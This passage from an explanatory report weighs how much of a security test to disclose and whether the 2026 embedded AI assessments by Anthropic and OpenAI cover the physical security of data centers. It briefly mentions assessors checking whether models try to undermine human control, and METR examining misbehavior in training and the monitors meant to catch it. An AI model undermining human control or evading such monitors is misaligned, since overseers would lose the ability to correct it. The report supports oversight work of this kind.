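A detailed test report would be very useful to an intruder, especially before the company has fixed the weaknesses it describes. But if a company withholds all its results, customers and regulators have only its word that the site is secure. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly share everything, but warns that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company.

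AI companies have run into the same problem with outside tests of their models. Contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required testers to get the company's written approval before publishing. Newer agreements give outsiders more freedom. Under the one described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, OpenAI may request redactions, but Transluce can disclose whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the complete findings. OpenAI's principles for outside assessments also give companies time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

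A data center operator could handle a break-in test in much the same way. Its board and the customers whose weights are at risk would get the full report. The public version could name the testers and give the number of sites they visited, serious weaknesses they found and weaknesses still unfixed, without revealing which door had failed. If the testers think the public version is misleading, they should be free to say so.

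### Whether the new outside assessments cover buildings

The assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in late 2026 don't appear to cover the physical security of data centers. Anthropic gives a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access to assess its models and safety practices (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team gets company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Sizov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. "Safety practices" could include site security, but Anthropic hasn't announced that METR will inspect fences, doors or guards.

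Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes testing models and their safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) is about AI that speeds up AI research.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, names four assessors:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
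- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models.
- METR will examine misbehavior in a large training run and the systems meant to catch it.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.

According to Constantin, OpenAI wants outsiders to test "access controls", but the term here refers to how AI agents interact with software restrictions, not to physical access.

Critics consider OpenAI's program too narrow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that it falls short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised, and researchers made a similar complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But even full employee access at an office wouldn't show an assessor whether guards at a distant rented campus respond to alarms. To check that, the companies would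 have to send physical security experts to the sites and get permission from the landlords and cloud providers.
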